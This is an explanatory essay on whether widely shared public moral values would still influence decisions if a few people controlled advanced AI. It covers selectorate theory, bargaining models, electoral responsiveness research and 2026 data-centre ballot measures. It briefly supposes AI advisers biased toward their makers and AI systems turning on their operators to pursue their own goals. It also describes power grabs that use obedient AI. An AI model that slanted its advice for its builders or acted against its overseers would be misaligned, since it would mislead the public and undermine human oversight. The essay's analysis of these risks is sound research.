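# Whether widely shared moral values would still shape decisions when a few people control advanced AI

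## Why agreement among the public may not settle what happens

Over the last few centuries, moral opinion in many countries has moved in the same direction on slavery, civil rights and the standing of women. Some philosophers and researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) expect this to continue. They think that most people, given time, good information and clever advisers, would come to agree on what matters, and that the future would go well as a result. Whether agreement would lead to a good future depends on politics as much as on ethics. A shared moral view changes events only if it influences the people who make the decisions, and advanced AI may leave the largest decisions to very few people.

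Suppose nearly everyone on Earth comes to believe that it is wrong to clear the last wild forests for power stations and data centres, but eleven people control the AI systems that survey the land, drive the machines, guard the sites and run what is built there. A logging company of the past needed loggers, who could walk off the job, and customers, who could buy elsewhere. The eleven need no loggers, and they are the main customers for their own data centres. Whether the clearing stops depends on how else, if at all, public opinion affects what they do.

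This is a case of power concentration, in which a small group can settle major questions without others' consent. The eleven are the controllers, the few people who decide what the most capable AI systems do.

### What it means for people to agree

A person's reflective values are what they would value after thinking carefully with good information. These can differ a good deal from their present values. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes them as "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process".

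Moral convergence happens when people who start from different moral views come to hold the same ones. This requires more than agreement on a single decision. A farmer, a Buddhist and a climate scientist might all oppose clearing a forest for unrelated reasons, and might disagree if someone proposed moving every animal to a comfortable reserve first.

Motivational convergence is moral convergence in which people also want to act on the shared view. The extra condition matters because people don't always want to do what they believe is right. Many accept that they ought to give more to charity and still don't. Philosophers called internalists think a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation with it, while externalists think a person could come to believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal.

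### Whose agreement counts

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine the hope that people will reach agreement that is widespread, accurate and motivational. Agreement is accurate if people converge on a correct understanding of what makes the future good. It is motivational if they are significantly moved to pursue the good whatever it turns out to be, so that someone who learned that a favourite cause was a mistake would drop it.

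The "widespread" condition is easy to misread. It leaves out people who have no say over what happens. The definition refers to "most people with power", and in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay, MacAskill writes of "future decision-makers". When Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss cases where only some people converge, they count that fraction "weighted by the power they have".

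Agreement can be counted by heads or by power, and the two counts can differ widely. In the forest case, to use invented figures, 95% of people oppose the clearing but together direct only 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, a crude measure of their power to decide. The eleven direct the other 97% in equal shares, and none of them objects to the clearing. A campaign that won over every remaining doubter outside the eleven would raise the headcount to almost exactly 100% but leave the power-weighted figure at 3%. Persuading six of the eleven would not noticeably change the headcount, but it would raise the power-weighted figure to about 56%.

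The views of the eleven need not differ this much from the public's. If a lottery had picked them from a public that was 95% opposed, there would be a more than 99.99% chance that at least six were opponents, and about a 57% chance that all eleven were. A large gap therefore needs an explanation. Perhaps unusual people are more likely to gain control, or perhaps having control gives people interests and habits that the rest of the public lacks.

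Minority views are more likely to be left out, even with a fair lottery. If one person in a hundred holds a view, there is about a 90% chance that none of the eleven does. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about concentrated power largely for this reason. In the route to a very good future that they find most promising, a minority with the right values gets much of what it wants through moral trade, an exchange in which at least one side gives something up for an outcome it thinks is morally better, but a minority with nobody among the powerful has little to offer in such a trade.

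### Could one ruler be enough?

If convergence were strong enough, the number of people in charge would hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on such a view, a single dictator ruling the whole world might well steer it to a mostly-great future, by which they mean one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The dictator would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this view, but they report that a surprising number of people who read earlier drafts held it. MacAskill adds that some people he has talked to hold it while doubting that there are objective moral facts. Neither text gives a count, so this is an impression from feedback and conversation. Still, the appeal is easy to see, because if 95% of the public share a view, the odds are 19 to 1 that a ruler drawn at random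 from that public shares it too.

They first doubt that present agreement proves much. People of very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these help with almost any goal, and the agreement could dissolve once technology lets each person pursue ultimate aims directly. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate. If such pressure explains much of today's agreement, there is little reason to expect a dictator with obedient AI to share it, since he would need other people's approval and cooperation less than any ruler in history.

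People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. A footnote in the paper models reflection as a random walk on a plane. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, and is √2 times the expected distance of either from the start. The model leaves out any force that might pull the walkers towards one place. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether such a force exists, so the model illustrates divergence but gives little reason to expect it.

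Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, people might well end up with the same moral beliefs, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct ethics to strike most people as strange, even alien. A ruler might learn it and feel no urge to act on it, or might prefer not to learn it. If there are no such facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for different people to reach the same views through reflection. Even two rulers who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best.

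This last argument is strongest when the target is a nearly ideal future. Deciding to leave a forest standing takes much less precision than working out the best use of a galaxy, so a ruler could manage the first and still fail at the second. For ordinary questions, doubts about motive carry more weight. Today's politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think people may use very intelligent AI in the same way. Someone could permit only reflection that leaves a religion or an ideology untouched, or could find the conclusions of a more reflective self repellent and ignore them. The ruler may also be selfish, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that enormous wealth would change that. They conclude that widespread, accurate and motivational convergence is unlikely. Moorhouse later softened this a little in the *Better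 Futures Discussion Thread*, where he called it coherent to trust the processes that guide the future to converge on what is valuable. He judged such views less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed".

Seth Herd takes the optimistic side in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Herd argues that past rulers did much of their harm out of fear, greed or bad information. He thinks a ruler with an obedient and honest superintelligence would be safe, rich and well informed, and so would tend to become a better person over decades or centuries. He puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90–99% and of very bad ones at 1–10%, though he says repeatedly that these are guesses. He regards a single ruler as at most the best of several bad options.

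One reader of Herd's 2026 debate with the writer cousin_it, on the risks of AI that obeys one person or a small group, answered that comfort breeds complacency. The reader argued that it would be surprising if a three-year-old who got whatever he asked for, and never met a difficulty he didn't request, grew into the best version of himself. Herd replied that the ruler need not change, because anyone with slightly more goodwill than ill will could tell the AI to make people's lives better. This differs from the argument that security improves character, and it gives less reason to expect the forest to be spared, since a ruler who generally wishes everyone well may still want the land.

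Public opinion has very little influence in Herd's account. Rulers used to treat their subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty and labour. An AI-backed ruler would need neither, so how that ruler treated everyone else would be, in Herd's words, "wholly the result of their preferences". Herd does expect the ruler to hear criticism and ask the AI whether the critics have a point, but nothing obliges the ruler to ask.

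### The opposite worry

Without Herd's confidence in the ruler's character, one might fear that agreement among everyone except the controllers would change nothing. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, comes close to this view. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her work for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she argues that automation could lower the value of human labour and let small groups with large AI workforces do what once took the cooperation of many. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, says that law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes could all formally remain but "cease to have much effect". This would not require a coup. In one scenario from the 80,000 Hours interview, Americans still vote, and the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape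 what people read and believe.

In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill says he thinks that even democracies could well turn autocratic once nobody needs human labour for the economy or the army. He also thinks that whoever controls superintelligence might control the world, if only because the superintelligence's labour would soon make up more than 99% of the economy.

These arguments concern a situation that nobody has yet observed, and "not much effect" does not mean "no effect". Still, they show why the number of people who share a view is, by itself, poor evidence of what will happen. According to Qureshi's summary, this kind of power concentration may happen even though almost nobody wants it.

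### Six ways for public values to reach the controllers

A channel is a way for the public's values to change what the controllers do. A channel exists if the controllers would act differently were the public to hold the opposite view and everything else to stay the same. If the public wants a forest protected and the controllers spare it only because they like birdwatching, the public gets what it wants, but there is no channel because its values didn't affect the decision. There is also no channel if the controllers first used their hold on the news to teach the public to share their taste, because then the controllers are shaping the public's values. There are six candidate channels.

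- Elections: voters who share a view can choose a government that will enforce it, provided that governments can still compel the controllers.
- Withheld work, taxes and consent: people can stop working, paying or obeying, which moves the controllers only if they miss what they have lost.
- Refusal from inside: soldiers, officials and technical staff can decline to carry out an order that they and the public think wrong, and so might AI systems whose developers trained them to refuse it.
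- Spending and bargaining: people can boycott what the controllers sell, or offer them something in return for a change of conduct.
- Norms of legitimacy: shared rules about who may rule, and how, can restrain controllers who expect others to resist or condemn a breach.
- Conscience: the arguments and criticism that moved the public may reach the controllers too, and change what they themselves want.

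Two assumptions hold for all six. The first is that nearly everyone outside the controlling group has already come to share a moral view and wants to act on it. This is generous, since Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence of the kind they define is unlikely. They also mention a study, which they had not vetted, that found a growing gap over forty years between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and euthanasia. But the assumption makes it possible to examine whether the public can influence decisions separately from whether it agrees, and a channel that does not work for a united public would hardly work better for a divided one. The assumption also does not require the shared view to be correct, and a working channel would carry a mistaken consensus as readily as a sound one.

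The second assumption is that the AI systems do what their controllers want. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adopts much the same premise and concedes that it is "a tall ask". If the assumption were false, the eleven would not be in control, and the public would have to worry about the AI systems' own goals. The assumption excludes systems that turn on their operators to pursue those goals, but it allows for refusals that developers built in on purpose. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove such safeguards once they became inconvenient.

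## Working out who decides and what they still need from other people

Judging whether the public can influence the people who control AI requires knowing who those people are, and official titles can mislead. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours gives an invented example. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that matches human scientists at AI research. Worried about China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Apex later plans to merge with a rival, which would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize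 the council outright but don't need to.

A list of controllers based on seats would have nine names, but one based on what happened to the merger would have only a few, all at the companies. A safer method is to start from a particular decision, such as clearing the forest, and ask who could order it, whose refusal would stop it, who could remove those people, and where they all get their information. Asking where the council gets its information reveals Apex's role. The answers may differ between decisions, since a government might control where its army goes while a company controls which orders the army's software will carry out.

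### How so few people could end up deciding

Hadshar describes three routes: power grabs, economic dominance, and the public losing its ability to understand what is going on. In a power grab, a small group uses AI to seize an institution, for example through a military coup.

A company or country could come to dominate the world economy without seizing anything, if it outgrew everyone else for long enough. In a made-up example, a company that started with 1% of the world's output and doubled in size every year, while the rest of the world stayed the same size, would pass 99% in its fourteenth year. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns even 1% of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that many complications make such runaway growth less likely.

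The route through public confusion is the least studied. Companies and governments may hide what their systems can do, events may move too fast for people to follow, and AI advisers may favour the firms that built them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi objected that most people still get their news from mainstream outlets and are harder to fool than many fear. Hadshar replied that she expects people to get their news through AI, and that she worries less about the general public than about the smaller groups who check the powerful, such as journalists and judges. She is most concerned about the routes combining, since money buys political influence and a confused public is slow to object.

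All of this could happen while elections continue. In the scenario where voters choose whoever offers the best material benefits, small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so voters choose only among people those companies find acceptable. Change may also come too fast for an election every few years to decide much. Qureshi argued that voters distrust AI companies and would punish politicians who gave in to them. Hadshar replied that voters might care more about other things, such as larger handouts, and not notice the loss of checks on power until later. That reply is weaker if nearly everyone already shares a moral view and wants to act on it, but the choice of candidates and the speed of events would still be obstacles.

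### What the controllers need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments serve their people as well as they do largely because they need them. States have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and even tax collection depends mostly on voluntary compliance. Governments that wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a dictator also needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, unless obedient AI can do those jobs.

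Companies need customers as well, and both companies and governments need other people to recognise their authority or their property. Put together, the needs look like this:

| What controllers need | Who could withhold it | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employees, contractors, repair crews | AI and robots that do the same jobs and maintain themselves |
| Revenue | Taxpayers, lenders, investors | Income from automated production that the controllers own |
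| Force | Soldiers, police, guards | Automated weapons that obey the controllers |
| Administration | Officials, judges, people who comply unforced | AI that keeps records, inspects and enforces |
| Customers | Households, other firms | Production for the controllers' own use |
| Information | Staff, journalists, citizens who report problems | Sensors and AI analysis that the controllers trust |
| Recognition | Courts, other states, the public | Enough strength to ignore a refusal |

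An entry in the middle column is only a start. For example, the eleven people who want to clear the forest might need a crew of forty to repair their turbines. We would still need to know how much the eleven would lose if the crew walked out, how soon they could replace the crew, and whether the forty would act together. The forty presumably dislike the clearing as much as everyone else does, but the eleven could offer each of them a very large salary to keep working.

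### Why it matters how many people they need

Selectorate theory is about that kind of offer. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it, most fully in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the model more briefly. The model assumes that leaders want to stay in office and, beyond that, to keep as much money as they can for their own purposes.

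The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the senior officers under a military regime. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power, and it can be less than half. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, quotes the team's example of a two-party parliament, where a prime minister needs half the legislators and each legislator needs about half the voters in a district, so the prime minister needs about a quarter of the voters overall. The theory also covers companies. Harvard Growth Lab's talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* treats shareholders as the people with a formal say.

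Each round, the leader spends a budget on public goods, which benefit everyone, and private rewards, which go only to coalition members. The leader keeps whatever is left. A challenger makes a rival offer, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two.

Suppose a country's budget is 100 units, and spending all of it on clean water would be worth half a unit to each person. A leader who needs 10 supporters can give each of them 10 units, which they would much prefer to the water. A leader who needs 100,000 supporters can give each of them only 0.001 units, so the water is worth 500 times as much to them. The two offers are equal at 200 supporters, so private rewards are the cheaper way to keep people loyal only when the leader needs fewer than that. When the leader needs more, even opponents get clean water, although the leader may care nothing for them.

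The 10 supporters will not actually get 10 units each. A challenger can offer them the whole budget this year but can't credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. New leaders learn whom they like best only after taking office, and then they drop the rest. If the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, a supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of a place in the new leader's lasting coalition. That risk lets the present leader pay less. In a simplified version of the model, with private rewards only, the leader has to spend

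m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

where R is the budget and δ is how much supporters value next year's reward compared with this year's. With R = 100, δ = 0.9, and 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, m is about 10. Each supporter gets about 1 unit and the leader keeps 90. If the selectorate had only 20 members, the leader would have to spend about 18. So a leader does best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues liken to a dictatorship where everyone can vote in rigged elections. Someone in that position has little reason to take the vote away.

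### How good the evidence is

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared Tanzanian districts. Districts with small winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, which the researchers class as private rewards, while districts with large coalitions got better access to health care and more homes with electricity.

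Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the 2003 book's comparisons between countries had not controlled for democracy itself, only for the part of each country's democracy score that the sizes of the coalition and selectorate could not predict. Democracies tend to have large coalitions, so this method credited coalition size with effects that might belong to democracy. When Clarke and Stone used the full democracy score, the estimated effect of coalition size on government spending went from 2.32 to −4.47, and most of the book's other main findings did not hold up either. In their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the statistical criticism but maintained, based on new tests, that coalition size predicts how much leaders provide in public goods and private benefits.

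If leaders look after the public because they need a large coalition, a democracy whose leaders came to need only a few people because of AI would start to neglect everyone else, even with its constitution intact. If democratic habits and institutions are the reason, leaders might keep looking after the public for some time after the need had gone. The theory is also difficult to apply to a small group of controllers. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of its use for autocracies, questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much where no working rules govern how one leader replaces another, and the eleven may well have no such rules.

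### When the coalition shrinks to nobody

As the necessary coalition shrinks, the theory predicts fewer public goods and more money left for the leader. In the simplified version above, total spending is still about 10 units when the coalition is cut from ten people to one, so the one remaining supporter gets all 10. That person could still defect to a challenger, and the leader has to pay to prevent it. The last indispensable engineer or general could therefore become extremely rich shortly before the leader stops needing them. At that point, challengers have no one to recruit, and spending drops abruptly to zero.

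Beyond that point the theory gives no guidance. *Selectorate Theory*, a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, includes the premise that no leader can rule alone. In the model, leaders can also spend the money they keep however they like, whether on protecting every forest in the world or on paving them. The theory was never meant to explain what rulers want, which is most of what remains to explain once a ruler needs nobody.

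Supporters might prevent things from getting that far. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, find that leaders want smaller coalitions but that members usually resist, because any of them might be dropped. A leader who plans a purge therefore has to keep it secret. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called the country's leading figures to a meeting, announced a plot that was probably fictional, and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators. Guards escorted them out, and those who had not been named cheered. Twenty-two of the 68 were later executed. Generals who watched automated replacements arrive would have more warning than Hussein's colleagues did, and a reason to act while the leader still needed them. But they would be acting to protect their own positions, which might not protect the forest.

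### How much dependence is enough

People could lose their influence before machines can do everything, according to a simple bargaining model. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) studies a bargain between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. Mohseni notes that if the AI has no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is the people who control it. So the model can also describe a bargain between the public and those people.

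The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. The controllers' side is fully productive only if the public gets enough to keep its work and institutions going. Without the public, it produces a fraction θ of what it otherwise would. Suppose that people need a share x of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this is more than enough to keep them working. Controllers who care nothing for the public will accept such a deal only if

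θ < 1 − x

If x is 20%, controllers who share keep 80 units out of 100. Sharing leaves them better off if they could produce only 70 units without the public, but not if they could produce 85. In the second case, they would still depend on people for 15 units of output, but that is too little for exchange alone to maintain the public's old standard of living. More capable AI does not change this threshold by itself, because it multiplies output both with and without the public. Whether sharing benefits the controllers depends on what fraction of the output they could produce alone.

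People who supply nothing can still cause losses, for example by blocking a road or damaging a power line. If resistance would destroy 10 of the 85 units, the controllers would be left with 75 and would do better to share. But if AI made the controllers ten times as productive, the same damage would destroy only 1% of their potential output, and they would again do better on their own.

This basic version of the model treats humanity as one party, so what any worker supplies counts as leverage for everybody. Selectorate theory suggests that this overstates most people's leverage, because real controllers could pay the few people they needed and offer the rest nothing. Mohseni also extends the model by dividing humanity into groups, and asks which groups keep their leverage.

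### How far dependence has faded

The needs in the table will not all disappear at once. Mohseni names two developments that would end dependence on other people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, from raw materials to finished chips. Without those robots, people would still have to mine copper, pour concrete, and repair the machines that make chips, even if AI could do every office job. Mohseni adds that dependence might never end if new kinds of work for people kept appearing.

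In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar agreed that if office work is automated first, people could move into manual jobs and wages there could rise. She saw this as a possible opportunity to strengthen institutions before workers lose their leverage. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages also grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. High wages late in the process would therefore be poor evidence that workers' influence was safe.

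People who control advanced AI would also depend on chip supplies that a rival state could cut off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the West's dependence on Taiwan for advanced AI chips a critical vulnerability, since a blockade or an invasion could end the West's lead. Controllers in California might not need local office workers but still need Taiwan's chip factories and the navies that keep the shipping lanes open. They would also need electricity, which requires fuel, land, permits and line crews. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that if obstacles such as legal hurdles to new factories slow automation, most of the new wealth could go to people whose skills are still in short supply. That would help the public only if those people used their position for more than raising their own pay.

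Large organisations still rely on large numbers of people. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon needs about 1.5 million, more than ten times as many as the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. Headcounts are a rough guide because they don't show how many employees an organisation could do without. Hadshar said in the interview that if AI had stopped improving at that point, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range, but she is worried about later systems.

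Forecasts of when people will no longer be needed are not much help. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. For automating all human occupations, the equivalent date was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. 80,000 Hours also reports that several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years. It is more useful to take a particular group of controllers and ask, for each kind of help in the table, what would happen next month if it stopped.

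### Three arrangements of power

Who decides and what they still need from other people depend heavily on how many groups control advanced AI and whether governments can still compel those groups. Three cases cover most of the possibilities.

In the most dispersed case, many competing firms have comparable AI, and working states can tax, regulate and police them. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay this widely spread. AI that improves AI might yield only modest gains, so no developer gets far ahead, and existing laws and regulators might share out the benefits and prevent misuse. Controllers in this case depend on almost everything in the table. Customers and staff can go to a rival, and a firm whose AI did all its work would still need courts to uphold its contracts and a government to let it operate. Politicians still need votes. Competition can also work against the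 public, since a firm that gave up the forest might lose the land to one that didn't.

In the intermediate case, a handful of firms and governments hold the most capable systems. They depend most on each other, because one has the best models, another has the chip factories, and a third has the army or the land. Each can therefore refuse the others something important, but a refusal reflects the public's values only if whoever refuses has some reason to listen to the public. An elected government might have such a reason, while a company that sells mainly to the rest of the group might not. Some ordinary people would still matter a great deal, particularly those who build and repair the hardware, but they would be few enough that the group could afford to reward them privately.

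In the most concentrated case, one person or one tightly knit group has no serious rival anywhere. It doesn't need foreign recognition and faces no outside commercial or military threat. It may still need technicians, guards and officials for as long as machines can't replace them, and the members of a group may need one another. Six of the eleven could perhaps stop the other five from clearing the forest. If one of the eleven held the only working password, the others would lose that check. With full automation, every row of the table would be empty, so the public would have nothing to withhold.

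The actual situation may mix sole rule with bargaining among many parties. One company could lead the world in AI while dozens of states controlled the minerals, electricity and ports it needed. It would look like a sole ruler to its employees but like one bargainer among many to a foreign government, so what it needs from other people has to be listed separately for each decision.

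## Checking whether elections still bind the people who control AI

Most people would try voting first. If 95% of the public want the last forests left standing, they can elect a government that bans clearing them, and the eleven controllers will have to obey. For that to work, voters have to form the view, and a ballot question or a candidate has to offer them a way to vote for it. Then that side has to win, the winners have to make the ban law, officials have to enforce it, and the controllers have to comply.

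A chain like this can fail often even if each step usually works. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 53% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, since a government that wanted a law will usually try to enforce it. Still, honest vote-counting is evidence about only one of the six steps.

| Step | How it can fail | What an observer would see |
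|---|---|---|
| Voters form a view | Controllers shape what people read and hear | Opinion moves towards whatever the controllers have just begun to want |
| The view reaches the ballot | Every party avoids the issue | Large majorities in polls and no candidate to match |
| The view wins | Voters care more about other things | Opponents of the clearing elect its supporters |
| The winners legislate | Lobbying, vetoes, lack of time | Bills that stall, or pass without their main provisions |
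| Officials enforce the law | Agencies lack staff, expertise or will | Few inspections and fewer penalties |
| Controllers comply | Fines cost less than obeying, or the work can move | The clearing continues, perhaps across a border |

Hadshar's scenario, in which Americans keep voting while a few oligarchs decide what matters, combines failures at the first two steps.

### How closely policy follows opinion

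Most research on the subject skips the middle of the chain and compares what people wanted with what the government did. The best-known example is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). It covers 1,779 questions from American national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, Gilens and a team of researchers estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and those at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded where powerful interest groups stood and whether the change happened within four years.

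Taken separately, the views of average citizens, the well-off and interest groups each predicted what the government did. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while those for the well-off and interest groups were still 0.76 and 0.56. Once the model included what the well-off and interest groups wanted, adding what average citizens wanted hardly improved its predictions. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and several newspapers announced that the United States was an oligarchy.

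Bashir (2015) doubted that Gilens and Page's method could show that average citizens have almost no influence. The views of the middle and the well-off were very similar, with a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, which makes it hard to estimate each group's influence separately. Bashir ran a similar analysis on artificial data in which average citizens did have influence. It estimated their influence at essentially zero in over 20% of runs, even when their true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the well-off. Bashir also pointed out that the original model explained less than 10% of the variation in outcomes. Changes that neither income group wanted still happened 23% of the time.

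A simpler check is to look at who won when the middle and the rich disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups were on the same side in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases, or 89.6%. In the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. The rich had a larger edge when they wanted change, with 37% of the changes that only they favoured being adopted, against 26% of those that only the middle favoured. The poor did somewhat worse than either group. The middle's 87 wins don't prove that it had influence, since someone else may have pushed for the same results, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the rich nearly always win. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 Senate votes in *The Party or the Purse?* and also concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent.

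The argument was still going in 2026. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to get round the similarity problem by keeping only the policies on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. The political scientist Peter Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this choice created the result. The trouble is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses when someone combines them. Four invented policies show how it works:

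| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The rich like policies A and B more than the poor do, and they like C and D less. Within each pair, the policy with more support among the poor is more likely to be adopted. But across all four, support among the poor seems not to matter, because the average chance of adoption is 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of them are in favour. As support among the rich rises through the same levels, the average chance rises from 30% to 40% to 50%.

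Two very different rules would produce exactly the numbers in the table, so we can't tell from it which one applies. Lawmakers might consider only what the rich want, or they might weigh both groups equally while policies that the rich prefer get a ten-point head start for some other reason, such as business lobbying.

Enns found much the same problem in the real data. When he simulated a government that gave rich and poor equal weight, Gilens's method produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, compared with 0.02 and 0.46 in Gilens's own results. When he removed the paradox and simulated a government that followed only the rich, the method wrongly showed the poor as having influence. He also argues that the method in the 2014 paper depends too heavily on how much survey error one assumes. His work undermines the evidence that American policy ignores ordinary people,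 but it doesn't show that policy follows them.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, accepted the point about method but asked Enns whether it changed the political conclusion much. Policies still passed more often when the affluent liked them more than others did, and Gelman found it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise steeply towards the very top. Enns agreed about the top but replied that these data don't cover it. In 2022, the 90th percentile meant a family income of just over $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The people who controlled the most capable AI would be far richer than that, and none of these studies measures what happens when a handful of such people disagree with everybody else.

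### When nearly everyone agrees

Researchers can tell whom a government follows only from cases where groups want different things. If 95% of the rich and 95% of the poor want a forest protected, and the government protects it, it may have been listening to both groups or to only one. In Gilens's data, majorities of the rich and the poor already agreed on most issues, and if their moral values converged, they would agree on almost all of them. A government that had stopped listening to the poor decades earlier would then still seem responsive to them, until the rich came to want something different.

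When people agree, the dispute about rich and poor also matters less in practice. If lawmakers follow only the well-off, and the well-off want what everyone else wants, the forest survives. The remaining contest is between the public and whoever still disagrees, which in the forest case means the eleven and the organisations they fund.

The nearest thing to evidence on that contest is the last part of Enns's paper, which compares the public as a whole with 43 interest groups. Policy tracked both to a similar extent, with coefficients of 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for the groups. Putting the extremes of both scales into Enns's equation gives a rough estimate of a proposed change's chance of passing: about 90% if the public and the groups both strongly favour it, 40% if only the public does, 33% if only the groups do, and 3% if neither does. Few real proposals come near these extremes, and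 the correlation behind the equation may have other causes. If the estimates are taken at face value, a united public has considerable influence, but it fails more often than not to win a change that organised interests are united against.

Getting a new policy adopted is hard in any case. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, Bashir reports, it happened within four years only 47% of the time. For the well-off, the figure was 52%. American institutions make it easier to block a law than to pass one, so the existing law matters a great deal. If clearing a forest requires a permit that the government rarely grants, opponents of clearing only have to stop the legislature from weakening the rule. If the landowner is already free to clear it, they need a new law, which has roughly even odds of passing and could take up to four years, while the clearing continues. A new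 technology often arrives before anyone has written rules for it, which would leave the public in the weaker position of needing a new law.

### Data centres on the ballot

The American elections of 3 November 2026 offer a small test of the whole chain. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot, 21 of them in Ohio, and that voters sided against data centres in all but one. Four Ohio towns, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned them outright. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among the voters' worries, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney,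 2026) adds pollution.

A local measure lets voters answer the question directly, so they don't need to find a candidate who agrees with them or weigh data centres against taxes and abortion. If the measure is binding, their answer becomes the rule without a vote in any legislature, though some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory. The town can also withhold the land and permission a developer needs to build there.

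Forty wins out of 41 is a poor estimate of what Americans in general would do, since measures of this kind tend to appear where opponents have already organised. Most of the reported reasons for these votes were also about the voters' own bills and surroundings, unlike the reasons behind ballot votes on farm animal welfare, for example. So the results are better evidence that voters can bind technology companies than that moral views can.

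A town's ban also applies only within that town, so a developer can build in any other place that allows it. The public could prevent all new data centres only if every place refused. If each of 41 towns were 90% likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would refuse is about 1%. Ohio alone already has more than 200 data centres in operation. A ban on construction also doesn't restrict what AI systems may do in data centres built elsewhere.

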